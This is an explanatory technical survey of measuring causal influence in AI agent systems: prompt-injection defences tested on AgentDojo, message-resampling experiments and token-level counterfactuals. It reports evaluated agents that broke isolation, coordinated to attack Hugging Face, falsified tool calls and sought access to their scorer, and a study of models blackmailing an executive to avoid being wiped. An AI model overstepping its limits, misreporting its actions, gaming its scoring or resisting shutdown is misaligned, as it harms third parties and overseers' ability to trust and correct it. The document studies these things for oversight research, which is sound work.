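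Costa and colleagues measured the effect on task completion and attacks using AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They compared a basic agent, an agent that never sees the contents of tool results, and FIDES, which hides only the parts that would make its context less trusted. The completion rates below are for GPT-4o without any attack, with the four environments weighted equally. The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers judged on inspection to be harmless or wrongly scored.

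| Agent | Tasks completed without label checks | Tasks completed with label checks | Successful attacks without checks | Successful attacks with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 84.3% | 41.9% | 152 | 0 |
| Agent that hides all tool results | 46.5% | 45.9% | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 60.6% | 50.0% | 21 | 0 |

Label checks halved the basic agent's success rate. Travel was the exception because many of its tools could safely run in an untrusted context. On Travel tasks, the basic agent with checks completed 73%, compared with 41% for FIDES. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's average advantage over the basic agent rose from 8% to 16%, so some of FIDES's failures with GPT-4o came from that model's difficulty in using the extra mechanisms. In some failures, the model confused the names of stored values.

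The zeros in the last column depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark targeted it, which nobody could do in advance for a real mailbox. They also excluded attacks that changed the wording of an answer without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything, although an explanation of the answer would have to include that influence.

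FIDES isolates untrusted data by putting them in named variables. To forward three emails, for example, the main model can tell the software to send the contents of a variable without reading them. If it needs a summary, it can pass the variable to a second model that has no tools and returns its answer in another variable. The untrusted text can still distort the summary, but it can't affect the main model's decision to send it. Some tasks don't allow this separation. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy was meant to prevent.

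Structured output handles some tasks where the next step depends on untrusted text. For example, the second model might answer "yes" or "no" to whether an email asks for a meeting, and the main model sees only that answer. An output with $k$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so this answer carries at most one bit about the email. That is too little to contain an attacker's instructions, but it can still determine whether the agent creates a calendar entry, so limiting the amount of information doesn't limit the size of its effect. Costa and colleagues left constrained outputs out of the tested version because few of the benchmark's tasks required them, so the table doesn't show their drawbacks.

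A more direct remedy is to estimate which messages influenced a reply. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that does this and then generates the reply again from those messages alone. In the fixed-fee example, B would write the same payment order without A's message, and the software could label the new order as trusted. The method requires extra computation for the analysis and the second reply. It also leaves a small loophole, because untrusted text might affect the software's choice of which messages to keep, which it makes after analysing all of them. FIDES could use such labels, but Costa and colleagues omitted them for simplicity.

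### Logs from 1,200 agents

An incident in July 2026 tested this kind of analysis on a far larger scale. While OpenAI was evaluating agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigators had the board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

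METR first checked how complete the record was by sampling 100 messages at random and having AI analysts search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The analysts found that action for 93 messages. For six more they found only a likely author or script, or an author whose transcript lacked the relevant period, and for one they found nothing. METR concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

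An earlier set of about 285 transcripts was much less complete. OpenAI had assembled it by searching for signs of the intrusion, but METR could find the author of only three of 15 sampled messages about the attack. OpenAI searched more carefully and found the author of six. In that set, the absence of a path between two agents would have been very weak evidence that no data had passed between them.

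Even a full transcript can be wrong. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified tool calls, so the recorded command or output differed from the real one. METR found these only on its third visit, with the larger dataset. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests, though it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. The transcripts also had no timestamps for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. One falsification seemed to predate the message board, probably because of an error in the order or timing.

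Despite these gaps, the investigators could follow assignments and ideas from one agent to another. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Two agents used the same convention for organising messages, and METR judged that the second had probably invented it independently. A third agent's transcript showed that the agent examined an example and copied it a few minutes later.

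It is harder to say how much the messages caused agents to join the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined quickly, with a sharp rise after one agent posted an important result. The timing suggests influence, as does some of the agents' written reasoning, such as "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But most of the agents used the same model, and many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they might have had similar ideas without the messages. OpenAI selected the larger set of transcripts by searching for references to the board, so the set has no comparison group of agents that had similar tasks but never found the board.

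Written reasoning explained behaviour that would otherwise look senseless. Some agents had found a way to produce correct answers without solving their tasks, yet they kept working instead of submitting those answers. Their reasoning showed that they expected the scoring system to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. According to METR, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. A record of data flow would show at most that the agents had read about such a check, not that they believed it applied to them.

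The evidence about motives is weaker. AI analysts tagged the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour. They tagged 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 25 as following another agent's assignment, and 21 as wanting to help their peers, with some agents in several groups. METR didn't have time to check these tags carefully, and it found that the analysts often adopted the perspective of the agent they were reading about. The analysts were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that about 5% of the attacking agents also used. Even a correct tag identifies only the reason an agent wrote down, which may differ from what caused its decision.

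The records didn't show the causes of some behaviour. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, and METR doesn't know why. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments, but the investigation didn't cover the behaviour's origins in training. METR also had no access to the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. The investigators could therefore read what an agent did after receiving a message but couldn't remove the message and run the agent again.

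## What does resampling a message show about its causal effect?

METR's investigators couldn't run a resampling experiment. In this kind of experiment, the analyst restores a run to the point just before a message, replaces the message with a different one, and regenerates everything that follows many times. She does the same with the original message in place and compares the two distributions of outcomes. The procedure doesn't require access to the models' weights. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) applies it to teams of two to ten agents that read only what the trace records. If an agent also reads something outside the trace, the analyst can't fully restore its situation.

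### Two effects of one word

In the two-agent example, A sends "yes" with probability 0.6, and B succeeds with probability 0.9 after "yes" and 0.2 after "no". An analyst who forces the message to "yes" in one set of runs and to "no" in another will find an effect of

$$0.9-0.2=0.70.$$

Suppose instead that A sent "yes" in a particular run, and the analyst wants to compare that message with what A would typically have sent. She keeps the "yes" in one arm and lets A draw a new word in the other. The effect is now

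$$0.9-(0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.2)=0.9-0.62=0.28.$$

The 0.70 measures how sensitive B is to which of the two words it receives, regardless of how often A sends each. The 0.28 also depends on those frequencies. It equals $0.4\times0.70$ because a fresh draw differs from the observed word only 40% of the time. If A sent "yes" in 99% of runs, B would be just as sensitive, but the effect relative to a fresh draw would shrink to 0.007. A developer who wants to know whether B relies too heavily on A needs the 0.70, while the 0.28 is better for explaining why one run went better or worse than usual.

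Effects relative to a fresh draw also add up over a run. If B receives "yes" and still fails, A's word raises the expected success rate from 0.62 to 0.90, and B's answer then lowers it to 0. The two draws contribute +0.28 and −0.90, which sum to the total change of −0.62. Neither kind of effect shows how this run would have gone with another word and the same random draws, because both are averages over many continuations.

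With 100 continuations in each arm, the standard error of the 0.28 is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{100}+\frac{0.62\times0.38}{100}}\approx0.06,$$

so a 95% interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.39. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 3,300 continuations per arm. A single pair of runs is nearly worthless, because two runs of the unchanged system have different outcomes 47% of the time. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) uses such pairs to train coding agents. In one case, the agent fixed a bug after reading a test file, and failed in a second continuation where it read the documentation instead. The training method gave the first choice a credit of $1-0=1$, but the paper warns that one pair doesn't establish an action's causal contribution.

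### Replaying the original message

The control that Pothuru and colleagues had not yet run is to keep the original message and regenerate what follows it. Without this control, the analyst compares the new runs with a single recorded outcome, which can mislead. Suppose A greets B before sending its word, and the greeting has no effect. In the recorded run, A sent "no" and B failed. When the analyst replaces the greeting and regenerates the rest, 62% of runs succeed. The greeting appears to have mattered only because A drew its word again. With the original greeting, 62% of regenerated runs also succeed, so the comparison correctly gives an effect of zero.

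Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this control in a benchmark for models that diagnose failed runs. The diagnosing model chooses a step $t$ and a replacement $a'$ for the agent's action $a_t$. Its score is

$$\hat\rho(t,a')=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}Y_j(t,a')-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}Y_j(t,a_t),$$

where $Y_j$ is 1 if continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, and $k=5$. The tasks take place in a simulated online retailer. On 62 failed runs, the highest-scoring of 13 models improved success by 51.3 percentage points. Canale and Soulis had kept only failures from which the agent rarely recovered by itself, and the average recovery rate was 3.5%. The control would matter more for less consistent failures. They also acknowledge that a successful repair doesn't have to be at the earliest cause, since a later action can sometimes undo a mistake.

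*Causal Agent Replay* compares redrawn steps with the observed run and handles the same problem by selecting the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This is the last point where a new decision could still have rescued the run. With few continuations, the intervals are wide, so this rule could miss a modest late effect and select an earlier step.

When a failure requires two mistakes, it can't be properly attributed to a single step. For such cases, *Causal Agent Replay* uses a second method that averages each step's contribution over many combinations of other steps held at their original values. In a synthetic test with two equally necessary mistakes, this method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, against a true total of 0.91. The paper's validation covers only synthetic models of this kind.

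All these methods measure total effects. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that a step with almost no direct effect can still have a large total effect by changing what an agent chooses to do at a later step.

### Sentences in a chain of thought

Much of this approach comes from research on how a single model reasons. Earlier researchers often interrupted a chain of thought and forced an immediate answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model finish instead. For each sentence $S_i$, they generated 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence $T_i$ at that point. They then defined

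$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big].$$

Here $A$ is the final answer with the original sentence and $A'$ is the answer after resampling. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. The condition $T_i\not\approx S_i$ keeps only continuations in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original, as measured by a small model that turns sentences into vectors. In the two-agent example, this condition would discard every resampled message that repeated "yes", so the comparison would give 0.70 instead of 0.28.

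Bogdan and colleagues analysed 20 chains of thought from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten difficult maths problems. Sentences that stated plans or expressed doubt had the most influence on the answer, whereas forcing the model to answer had suggested that calculations mattered most.

One problem shows why the methods disagree. The model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five base-16 digits with four binary digits each make 20, and the accuracy of its continuations fell steadily. In the 13th sentence it began converting the number to decimal, which eventually led to the correct answer of 19, and accuracy rose sharply at that sentence. Forced answers did not show this rise because the model had not yet done the conversion.

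The same continuations give the effect of each sentence on every later one:

$$\text{importance}(S_i\to S_j)=P(S_j\text{ occurs}\mid S_i)-P(S_j\text{ occurs}\mid T_i\not\approx S_i).$$

A sentence counts as occurring if a continuation contains one with similar meaning. A positive value means that $S_i$ makes $S_j$ more likely, and a negative value means that it makes $S_j$ less likely. The values for all pairs form a matrix, and an analyst could build the same matrix for messages between agents. As a check, Bogdan and colleagues built a second matrix by blocking attention to one sentence at a time and measuring the change in later token probabilities. The two matrices agreed weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention was meant to isolate direct effects.

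A sentence can have a large effect within one chain of thought without being essential to solving the problem. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compared continuing from points in a chain of thought with starting from scratch, using the same total computation. It found a point with value that a fresh start couldn't reproduce in only one of 178 experimental cells. The 13th sentence still changed the course of its own attempt, but another attempt might have reached the same idea by a different route without extra computation.

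### When the same content comes back

Replacing a sentence doesn't stop the model from making the same point later. Macar and colleagues, who presented *Thought Branches* at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, therefore measured a sentence's resilience. They resample from the sentence, look for the most similar sentence anywhere in the new continuation, and resample again from there if the similarity is above a threshold. Resilience is the number of rounds that the content survives. They also defined a stricter importance score, which uses only continuations where the content never returns:

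$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_j\not\approx S_i\text{ for all }j\ge i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big].$$

Macar and colleagues tried both measures on a scenario where a model acts as a company's email assistant. The emails reveal that an executive is about to wipe the assistant and is having an affair. The researchers tested four reasoning models: two Qwen models, a Nemotron model based on Llama, and DeepSeek R1. For each model, they took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Another model sorted the responses into six categories, ranging from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

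Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival," were the easiest to eliminate, lasting about one to four rounds of resampling. They scored about 0.001 to 0.003 on the stricter importance measure. For scale, if there were only two outcomes, the divergence between a 50% and a 53% chance of blackmail would be about 0.002. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence, a difference that the ordinary importance score had not shown.

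The researchers interpret this as evidence that the models' statements about survival did not drive their decisions, but they don't consider it definitive, because the text may not reflect a model's internal state. The experiment also leaves the emails about the wipe in the prompt throughout, so it removes the statements about survival but not the facts that led to them.

The stricter score has a selection problem, because continuations in which an idea never returns may differ in other ways. A continuation that never mentions a plan to threaten the executive will rarely end with a threat, whatever effect the original sentence had. This selection probably exaggerates the importance of planning sentences. It matters less for self-preservation, where the score was low anyway.

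In a group, the content can also return through another agent. Suppose a planner tells a writer that a report is due on Friday. The writer succeeds 90% of the time if it knows the deadline and 30% otherwise. If the analyst removes the planner's message, a calendar agent supplies the date in 80% of continuations, and the success rate is

$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.3=0.78.$$

The effect of the message is therefore $0.90-0.78=0.12$, while the effect of knowing the deadline is 0.60. Estimating the second effect by resampling would require checking every later message, tool result and memory entry for the deadline. A similarity search might miss a paraphrase such as "by the end of the week", and some of the text may be in a context the analyst cannot read. If the date comes from a stored document, resampling the agents will not remove it, so the analyst has to edit the document too. How to divide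 credit between two agents that supply the same fact is a separate question.

### Replacements that the sender could have written

The choice of replacement can hide an effect. Macar and colleagues call a replacement on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it after the preceding text, and off-policy otherwise. They tried to deter blackmail in one scenario and whistleblowing in another by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from another model or from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy versions, they sampled many candidates at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

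The off-policy sentences had small, unstable effects, whereas on-policy sentences had larger, more consistent effects, and some eliminated the behaviour entirely. In the blackmail scenario, the models continued as if the sentence had not been inserted after 24.5% of handwritten insertions but only 11.4% of resampled ones. For instance, after the handwritten line "Actually, I'm not sure about this," one model went on discussing who had a keycard.

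Macar and colleagues attribute the difference to unfamiliar text, which can cause a model to correct or ignore the edit. The resampled sentences may also have been more relevant, since a sentence like "However, that's speculative" responds to the claim before it, while a general expression of doubt could go almost anywhere. The pattern didn't hold on maths problems, where the model ignored 9.2% of handwritten sentences and 32.3% of resampled ones. Handwritten edits are therefore not always weak, but when one has no effect, that is poor evidence that the original text had no influence.

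When agent A sends a message to agent B, the relevant policy is A's, because A writes the message and B only reads it. A replacement should therefore be a message that A could have sent given everything in A's context. A fresh sample from A meets this condition automatically, but a message written by B's model may not, even if B handles that kind of text well. Testing B on messages that A would never send can measure B's robustness, but it doesn't explain how this pair of agents normally behaves.

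A's context usually also contains a copy of the message. Changing only B's copy isolates the link between A and B, but A may later refer to something B never received. Changing both copies keeps the conversation consistent but gives A a history it didn't write.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which one of the assistant's turns came from a source other than the model. When asked only to continue, the models almost never mentioned the change, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did so at all. Some models could detect such changes when asked directly. A model that doesn't mention a replaced message may therefore still have detected it, and the replacement may still have affected its behaviour.

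### Editing one turn of a conversation

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the method to whole turns. In their tasks, a simulated user reveals an instruction a piece at a time, and models perform worse than when they receive it all at once. Turn Surgery replaces one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", repeats the user's later messages exactly as recorded, and has the model write its later replies again. They found 977 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than with the full instruction. Before seeing any results, they selected 237 of these, which yielded 1,440 usable edits.

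At least one edit improved the outcome in 63.7% of the conversations. Averaged over conversations, 31.5% of the edits helped, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% did harm. A related test replaced all the earlier replies at once. Scores on a scale from 0 to 1 rose by 0.069 with short filler and by 0.068 with filler as long as the original replies, so the benefit doesn't seem to come merely from shortening the history.

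Chance is harder to rule out because Li and colleagues selected conversations that had gone badly and compared each edited version with the original score, not with a new run of the unedited conversation. Results varied even at temperature 0. When they repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, only 43 fell into the same class (better, worse or unchanged) in all three runs. Some conversations might therefore have improved if rerun without any edit. Chance could especially inflate the 63.7% figure because each conversation had about six chances to improve. If each edit had an independent 5% chance of an accidental improvement, about a quarter of conversations would show at least one.

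The fixed user messages also limit the conclusion. Suppose the model's original reply asked which year the user meant. After the edit, the user still answers "2024", although nobody asked. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, discuss the general problem for experiments in which people talk to chatbots. They imagine a therapist and an internet troll who are both given a rude chatbot. The therapist calms it down and the troll provokes it, so they have very different conversations despite receiving the same treatment. Turn Surgery measures how a reply affects the model's later work if the user says the same things regardless. When the other party is an agent, its fixed messages cut a causal path, as the cached search reply did in the example about Georgia.

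### Wrong answers that help

Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong but Useful*, tested messages between agents. Five agents each propose an answer with some reasoning, and an integrator reads the proposals and writes the final answer. The researchers stored the five messages and ran the same integrator with and without each one. The value of message $m_i$ in a set of messages $P$ is

$$\tau_i=\mathbb{E}[Y(P)]-\mathbb{E}[Y(P\setminus\{m_i\})],$$

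where $Y$ is 1 if the final answer is correct. They also ran the integrator twice on identical inputs to measure the noise. At temperature 0, the two outcomes differed 2.1% of the time for Gemma, an open model from Google, and 7.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Some of the messages that helped Gemma contained wrong answers. In one problem about rolling metal, a message gave a formula that leads to the correct 7.00 mm but stated the answer as 1.73 mm. The integrator was right in 13 of 40 trials with all five messages and in none of 20 without this one. It was right in 19 of 20 when a different wrong message was removed instead.

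In separate trials, Yang and colleagues tested the wrong-answer messages that had earlier seemed helpful. The integrator did 25.5 percentage points better with these messages than without them. Because any added text might have an effect, they also replaced each message with neutral text of the same word count in the same position. The integrator did 20.0 points better with the original messages than with the neutral text (95% interval 7.6 to 32.2). The other 5.5 points are the difference between neutral text and no message.

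When the researchers retested 73 candidate messages with 20 new repeats each, 34 passed. Estimated upper limits on the expected number of false positives ranged from 11.4 to 20.8. This is good evidence that the content of the selected messages helped, but it doesn't show how common such messages are. The effects averaged 35% of their original size, and such shrinkage is typical when researchers select the largest effects from noisy data. The evidence for gpt-oss was much weaker.

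Fixing the messages and the integrator isolates one link in the graph. The senders can't respond to a change, and no later agent can correct the integrator or repeat what the missing message said. The measured value also depends on the other four messages. For example, a formula might be decisive if no other message includes it but useless if two others do. The senders and the integrator always came from the same model family, so the experiment doesn't establish that a message would help a receiver from a different family.

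*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) uses a similar comparison for agents whose final step is an action. It delivers the real message, hides it, or substitutes a neutral one in the same format, always from the same frozen history. The paper limits its conclusions to the histories and tasks it tested, and doesn't attribute the effects to particular features of a message. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) follows a message's effect further, into the receiver's activations.

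### Effects spread over many messages

Testing messages one at a time works poorly when each has only a small effect. Macar and colleagues demonstrated this by giving a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." On 40 questions, the hint made the model choose that answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each of these questions, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. For every $i$, they copied its first $i$ sentences into a prompt with no hint and sampled 100 continuations.

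The hinted answer became more common as the copied part grew longer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The hint had influenced many small decisions. For example, the model wrote "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, 30% less often when it had seen a hint. But the researchers chose chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer, and any argument for an answer probably makes that answer more likely as it goes on. Copying arguments that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would help distinguish these explanations.

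If 30 messages from an agent each raise the chance of some outcome by one percentage point, and their effects add, the combined effect is 30 points. With 100 continuations per arm and outcome rates near 50%, the standard error of each message's estimated effect is about seven points, so none of the individual effects would be detectable. Reducing that error to half a point would take 20,000 continuations per arm. Transplanting all 30 messages into a run where their sender never saw the hint measures their combined effect in one comparison, but doesn't show which messages mattered most.

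Long runs are expensive even when the effects are large. The failures in Canale and Soulis's benchmark averaged 66 steps. Generating 100 continuations from every step of such a run takes

$$100\times(66+65+\dots+1)=221{,}100$$

steps, if each continuation is as long as the part it replaces. Canale and Soulis avoid this by testing one step per diagnosis with five continuations in each arm. The standard error for one failure can then be as high as 32 points, so only averages over many failures are informative.

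When runs resemble one another, resampling many of them a few times each can be more efficient than resampling one run many times. Macar and colleagues did this in a study of how a Qwen model screens résumés. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version of a résumé, resampled only once from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per résumé. Averaging within a cluster gives a usable estimate of the effect of a type of sentence, though not of a sentence in a particular run. For one résumé, the sentence "But the question is whether to interview" raised the chance of an interview by 4.9 percentage points, apparently because it made clear that the model wasn't making the final hiring decision. The same design would suit agents that repeat a similar job thousands of times and exchange recurring types of message, such as test reports and requests for approval.

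## Can we say what one particular run would have been with a different message?

Resampling measures the effect of an intervention, averaged over new runs with their own random draws. An engineer investigating one failed run may instead want to know whether that run would have succeeded with a different message. This is a counterfactual question, which changes the message but keeps every random draw from the original run.

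Research on agents often uses "counterfactual" for interventions too. *Causal Agent Replay* describes its method as counterfactual attribution, although it redraws steps. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), which rewrites the speech of agents in a social-deduction game, reuses cached model calls up to the first rewritten speech and generates everything after it again. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) continues several versions of a system from one frozen history and notes that later model calls may still differ. A shared history removes the randomness before the change but not after it, so all three measure interventions in the sense used here.

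### Sampling as scores plus noise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined counterfactuals using a structural causal model. In such a model, every variable is a fixed function of its causes and a noise term that contains all its randomness:

$$V_i=f_i\big(V_{\mathrm{pa}(i)},\,U_i\big).$$

His procedure has three steps:

1. Infer the noise from what happened in the run.
2. Intervene by changing a message, a prompt or some other part of the system.
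3. Predict the new outcome by recomputing everything downstream with the inferred noise.

A language model's probabilities aren't enough for this, because they don't determine which token a given piece of noise selects. The Gumbel-max trick supplies a rule. For each token $v$, the software draws an independent number $G_v$ from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. It adds this number to the token's score $z_v$, already divided by the temperature, and picks the token with the largest total:

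$$\text{token}=\arg\max_v\,(z_v+G_v).$$

The choice is now a deterministic function of scores and noise, but each token still wins with its softmax probability. To check this, take the probability density that token $v$ has total $x$, multiply it by the probability that all other totals are lower, and integrate over $x$:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{z_v-x}\exp\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_w e^{z_w}\Big)\,dx=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}.$$

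(Continuous relaxations of sampling start from the same rule and smooth the maximum.)

In the two-agent example, A sends "yes" with probability 0.6. Suppose it sent "yes" in one run, and the analyst asks what would have happened under instructions that lower this probability to 0.3. Only the difference $L=G_{\text{yes}}-G_{\text{no}}$ matters. Under the original instructions, A sends "yes" when $L$ is above $\log(0.4/0.6)\approx-0.41$. Under the new ones, $L$ has to be above $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$. That happens in 30% of all runs, which is half of the 60% in which A originally sent "yes". With shared noise, A therefore still sends "yes" half the time, and B succeeds with probability

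$$0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.2=0.55.$$

With fresh noise, A sends "yes" only 30% of the time, and B succeeds with probability $0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.2=0.41$. With shared noise, if A originally sent "no", $L$ was too low for "yes" under either set of instructions, so A sends "no" again and B succeeds 20% of the time. Averaged over all original runs, shared noise gives $0.6\times0.55+0.4\times0.2=0.41$, the same as fresh noise.

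The 55% doesn't yet account for B's result, which is evidence about B's noise. We treat B's answer as a single draw and first consider the case where B succeeded. If A still sends "yes", B has the same input and the same noise, so it succeeds again. If A switches to "no", B succeeds with probability $0.2/0.9\approx0.22$. The counterfactual success rate for this run is then about 61%. If B failed, the rate is zero, because noise that makes B fail after "yes" also makes it fail after "no".

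### Recovering or storing the noise

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to generate what a given sentence would have been if an altered version of the model had produced it. The method doesn't need the original noise, because it samples noise that fits the observed text. At each position, it draws the winning token's total (score plus noise) from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log\sum_w e^{z_w}$. It then draws every other token's total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's score and cut off at the winning total. Subtracting the scores from the totals leaves the noise. Many noise values fit the same text, so repeating the procedure can give different counterfactuals. The method also needs the scores for the whole vocabulary, which commercial models that return only text don't provide.

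One of their tests used GPT2-XL with an edit meant to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the museum in Paris and generated a counterfactual for each. Of the counterfactuals, 54.6% gave Rome as the location, and the rest still mentioned Paris. Other details changed too. One original sentence said the Louvre was founded in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre, and its counterfactual said it was founded in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian. Ravfogel and colleagues interpret such changes as side effects of the edit or as associations in the model between places and other facts. Some of the changes probably follow from the word "Rome" itself, since every later token depends on it.

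Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, control the sampler from the start by storing the random number generator's state at each token. They can later regenerate the same noise, so each intervention has one counterfactual. In one example, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island but ends up alone. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. The story diverged after a few words with fresh noise, but with the original noise it stayed the same until the captain sighted the island, then ended with her lost love returning. Deleting "trusty" from the description of her ship altered only the last few words.

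Chatzi and colleagues also generated answers to 2,000 questions and made two separate one-token changes to each answer. For both models they tested, text regenerated with shared noise was closer to the original than text regenerated with fresh noise. This result confirms that the method preserves wording, as intended, but it can't show that the counterfactuals are correct, because nobody can observe the same draw under both conditions.

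Tools add noise that the analyst may not control. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, studied an agent that configures a mobile network and reports on its performance. Their software generates the agent's noise, so they know it. For the mobile network, they trained a neural network to infer the hidden conditions from the measurements, then simulated the changed configuration under those conditions. In 100 test cases, the mean absolute error for data throughput was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for rerunning the system with the new request. For delay, the errors were 0.35 and 0.52. The rerun used the test network rather than the simulator, but it did worse because it didn't use the original run's information about conditions. The test network was itself an emulator, however, and the simulator was a simplified version of the same software. Inferring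 the state of a live search engine or a customer's mailbox would be much harder.

### Why data can't settle the answer

A different sampler can give A the same probabilities but a different counterfactual. Suppose the software draws one number $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and A sends "yes" if $U<0.6$ under the original instructions and if $U>0.7$ under the new ones. The probability of "yes" under the new instructions is 0.3, as required, but no run that produced "yes" under the original instructions would still produce it under the new ones.

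| Noise model | A still sends "yes" after an original "yes" | B succeeds after an original "yes" | B succeeds after an original "no" | B succeeds on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise, shared | 50% | 55% | 20% | 41% |
| Fresh noise | 30% | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Uniform number, reversed rule | 0% | 20% | 72.5% | 41% |

No experiment on A's outputs can distinguish these models, because each run uses only one set of instructions. Statisticians therefore call the output that a run would have produced under different instructions non-identifiable. Reading the sampler's code would show which model is correct for that software, but a programmer could replace the sampler without changing any output probability.

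Counterfactual stability is an extra assumption that narrows the choice. If $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities before and after the intervention, and the original run produced token $v$, the counterfactual token can't be $w$ whenever

$$\frac{p'(v)}{p(v)}\ge\frac{p'(w)}{p(w)}.$$

In other words, the output can switch from $v$ to $w$ only if the intervention raised $w$'s probability by a larger factor than $v$'s. The new instructions make A's "no" more likely, so an original "no" must stay "no". Every counterfactual "yes" must therefore come from a run where A's message was already "yes", which determines the 50% in the first row.

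Stability also rules out some arbitrary switches, such as those that depend on the order in which a sampler lists the words. Suppose A can send "yes", "no" or "maybe" with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and an intervention changes these to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. A common sampler divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per word, each as long as the word's probability, and picks the word whose segment contains $U$. If the order is "yes", "no", "maybe", half of the runs that sent "no" switch to "maybe", although both words became more likely by the same factor. If the order is "no", "yes", "maybe", none of them switch. Sampling with Gumbel noise doesn't depend on the order and satisfies stability, though Chatzi and colleagues note that stability can fail when the software samples only from the most likely tokens, which is common.

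With three or more tokens, several noise models satisfy stability but can give different counterfactuals. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that Gumbel noise is the only choice within a narrower class, in which the software adds independent noise from one distribution to every token's score and picks the token with the highest result. They justify this class by its long use in research on human choice, not by evidence about language models.

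Some counterfactuals hardly depend on the choice. Suppose A sent "no" and B failed. Would B have succeeded after "yes"? Gumbel noise gives a probability of

$$\frac{0.9-0.2}{0.8}=0.875,$$

and no noise model in which B's noise is independent of A's can give less. The true answer must lie between 87.5% and 100%. The corresponding range for the change of instructions runs from 20% to 55%. An analyst can report such ranges without assuming stability at all.

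Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects to representing a random model as a deterministic one with hidden noise. In his account, the counterfactual output for a new prompt is whatever the model produces when run on that prompt, and the original output carries no information about it. This method works with any commercial model. He regards stability as an optional preference for outputs close to the original, useful for some purposes but unhelpful for finding small prompt changes that lead to a very different output.

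Beckers discusses single models, but his general rule can also be applied to a chain. The rule keeps an observed result wherever its direct causes are unchanged, so if B succeeded after "yes" and A sends "yes" again, B's success stands. Under the new instructions, the probability of success is then $0.3\times1+0.7\times0.2=0.44$, compared with 0.61 for Gumbel noise and 0.41 for a complete rerun. All three definitions are defensible but give different answers about the same run, which is a good reason not to blame an agent based on only one of them.

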